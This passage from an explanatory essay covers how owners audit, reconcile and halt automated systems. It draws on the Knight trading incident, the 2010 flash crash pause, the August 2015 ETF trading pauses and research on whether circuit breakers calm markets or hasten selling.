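Owners can look for such errors with an outcome audit. People who did not build the system judge a random sample of its decisions by what the owner wants, using information that the objective leaves out. If 2% of decisions are bad, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample has to be random because reviewing only complaints or low-confidence decisions would miss errors that nobody has noticed. One bad decision could be bad luck, so auditors also need to look for patterns. Obermeyer and colleagues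 found the hospital's error by comparing patients with the same score.

The owner can test whether the system achieves anything by using a comparison group, a small random share of cases left to an older method or to no action. The advertising program that pays €2 for a click now worth €1 would look successful if judged by its number of clicks. But if the company showed no advertisements to 1% of users, it could see that these users bought almost as much as the others.

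To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations, the comparison group needs roughly 8/*d*² cases. This assumes that the main group is much larger and that the owner accepts a 5% risk of a false finding and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. For *d* = 0.1, that means 800 cases. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and assigns 1% of them to the comparison group collects these cases in 80 seconds, and then has to wait for their outcomes.

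The method fails if the system's actions affect both groups. For example, a program that drives down the price of a share lowers it for everyone who trades that share. The method also fails if the owner compares only the number the system is set to raise, such as installs in the Google app-store experiment.

Reconciliation compares the system's own account with an outside record, such as an exchange's list of trades. When quantities must match exactly, one unexplained share is enough to reveal an error. At Knight, comparing shares ordered with shares traded every second would have detected the fault in about a second, after a loss of roughly $170,000. The check has to allow for brief mismatches while confirmations are in transit. Outside records can also expose a poor proxy, as the hospital's medical records did, but more slowly.

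### Who may stop the system?

A kill switch blocks new actions and cancels those still waiting. EU trading firms must have one under RTS 6. Whether to use it before anyone understands the fault is a matter of expected cost. Stopping first is cheaper if

chance of a real fault × loss per minute × minutes to investigate > cost of a needless stop

Suppose a needless stop costs $100,000 and an investigation takes five minutes. At Knight's rate of loss, a real fault would cost $50 million in that time, so staff should stop the system before investigating if the chance of a real fault is above 0.2%. An alarm that is false 99% of the time would still meet that threshold.

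False alarms would still be costly, at about $36 million a year for one needless stop a day. In the table above, raising the threshold to cut false alarms from one a day to one a year delays the alarm for a shift of 0.1 by about a second. In a real emergency, that delay would cost around $200,000 at Knight's rate of loss, so the higher threshold is clearly worth it in this example.

Knight's staff instead searched for the cause while the router kept trading, and their attempted repair made the problem worse. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate written procedures to guide employees through a serious technical incident. When reviewing its safeguards, Knight had also mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, equal to a little over a minute of its losses during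 the incident.

Whoever first sees a credible alarm needs the authority to stop the system, because finding a manager can use up the loss budget. Restarting is less urgent and can wait for senior approval. Software can have the same authority to stop the system when the budget is only seconds.

A single manual step can delay an otherwise automatic stop. In March 2020, US stock exchanges halted all trading four times after the S&P 500 index fell 7% from the previous day's close. Software checked the index every second and sent out the halt signal. CME, the futures exchange, did not receive this signal and learned of each halt on a conference call. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), CME's staff then halted the futures by hand about a minute late. Some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The New York Stock Exchange had anticipated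 each halt and opened the call in advance, so CME would presumably have taken longer to respond to an unexpected one.

Stopping a system also leaves the results of its earlier actions in place. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Many systems therefore need a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating that limits further harm. A trading program might close existing positions but open no new ones, and a fraud filter might return to a short list of fixed rules.

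A fallback should need as little information as possible, since it takes over when the information is in doubt. The fallback in Cruise's taxi was to pull over after a side collision, which was safe only if the software had correctly located the pedestrian. Staying still until somebody had checked would have required much less information.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

An exchange can also stop trading for everyone at once. In the flash crash, the fund company's sell program had no condition that would have stopped it, but CME's trading system checked for cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. According to FIA, the futures industry's association, if a cascade threatened to push the price down too far, the system paused trading for five seconds while still accepting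 new orders.

The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. CME Group says it brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing supports this, because the price stabilised immediately afterwards and then rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the sell program continued until 2:51, so the recovery began without any correction to the program's objective.

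CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. The market also recovered only partly at first. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. Five seconds is barely enough time for most people to read a screen, so much of the early response probably came from programs.

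### 24 August 2015: pauses that removed information

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares and funds. In the SEC staff paper *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain that the rule set a band around the average price of the last five minutes. For heavily traded securities, the band extended 5% in each direction, or 10% in the first fifteen minutes of the day. If the best price stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading paused for at least five minutes.

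On Monday 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after falls abroad. Trading paused 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) count 1,061 of these pauses in exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds (ETFs) that hold many shares and trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy found that trading paused at least once in 302 of 1,569 ETFs.

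Market makers normally work out what a fund is worth from the current prices of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those prices were missing because trading in some shares had paused and others had not yet opened. The New York Stock Exchange had opened only 54% of its securities by 9:40, ten minutes into the trading day. Pausing a fund removed another price that traders used to value related funds and options.

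The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that, of three funds that follow the S&P 500, SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the futures price while IVV broke away from it. Trading in IVV paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its best buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times the average. Options on paused funds also went longer without firm prices, even after the analysis allowed for the pauses.

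Firms' own safety checks made the shortage of buyers worse. Wilson and colleagues think some market makers' programs probably shut down because they treated the extreme prices as faults in their data feeds. Others reached their risk limits, which staff then had to override by hand. Shutting down would have been the right response to false prices, but these prices were real, and every program that withdrew left fewer buyers and made the prices more extreme.

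The pauses also held back the recovery, as over 60% of them stopped a rising price. The bands narrowed from 10% to 5% at 9:45, so a fund that had fallen nearly 10% without a pause could then rise only about 5% before one began. The rule had no condition for prices returning to normal. Exchanges removed the wider bands for some securities in February 2020.

A separate rule would have halted the whole market if the S&P 500 index had fallen 7%. It was not triggered because the official index relied on outdated information, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York, so it showed a fall of at most 5.2%, while SPY, which traded at current prices, fell 7.8%.

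The turmoil had other causes besides the missing prices. Wilson and colleagues point to QQQ, a fund that holds only shares listed on the rival Nasdaq exchange. Those shares all opened at 9:30, yet QQQ traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. The New York exchange had an interest in playing down its late openings, but the example is sound. Gerig and Murphy found that pauses were most common among funds where trading had surged and waiting orders had disappeared. The pauses seem to have worsened a shortage of buyers that had already begun.

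### Do trading pauses calm a market or hasten selling?

Investors cannot sell during a trading halt, so those who may need to sell in the next quarter of an hour have a reason to do so before it begins. Their sales push the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile as they approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely.

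They then examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to a halt, volatility and trading rose and further sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. But markets near a threshold also have bad news, which would raise volatility even without a circuit breaker, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem. The model can separate the two causes only under its own assumptions.

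China's experience fits the theory. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide breaker with a 5% threshold, which stopped trading on two of its first four days. The authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. China also limits each share's daily price movement, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) measured how strongly the upper limits attracted prices. By one measure, this attraction grew six-fold when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold, though only a small group of shares reached their upper limits during the collapse. The evidence on price limits in general is mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that they can calm trading, and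 calls the earlier findings controversial.

The MWCB Working Group judged the four American trading halts of March 2020 favourably. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within fifteen minutes of the end of each halt. But the group consisted of the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its own rules. It also had no comparable days without a halt. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen sees no obvious signs that the market had stopped working and suggests that it would probably have been fine without the halts, but this assessment also lacks a comparison.

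Whether a pause in trading helps may depend on why the price is falling. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which erroneous orders caused the fall, and found that circuit breakers and price limits with the same settings prevented it about equally well. The paper warns against applying the result to falls with other causes. That caution makes sense, because after an erroneous order the price is too low and a pause gives buyers time to notice, whereas after bad news the price still has further to fall and a pause only postpones the sales.

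The length of a pause should matter too. A five-second trading pause, like the one in 2010, gives investors little reason to rush, but a fifteen-minute pause may seem dangerous to someone trading with borrowed money. The longer pause also has a different purpose, which is to give people time to think.

Chen recommends setting wider thresholds in markets that normally move more, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone. These signs might include disappearing orders or funds trading far from the value of their holdings. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing halts on volatility instead of a fixed price, and calculates that this would weaken the magnet effect. But volatility rises with real news as well as errors, so this trigger would still stop some markets that are working properly.
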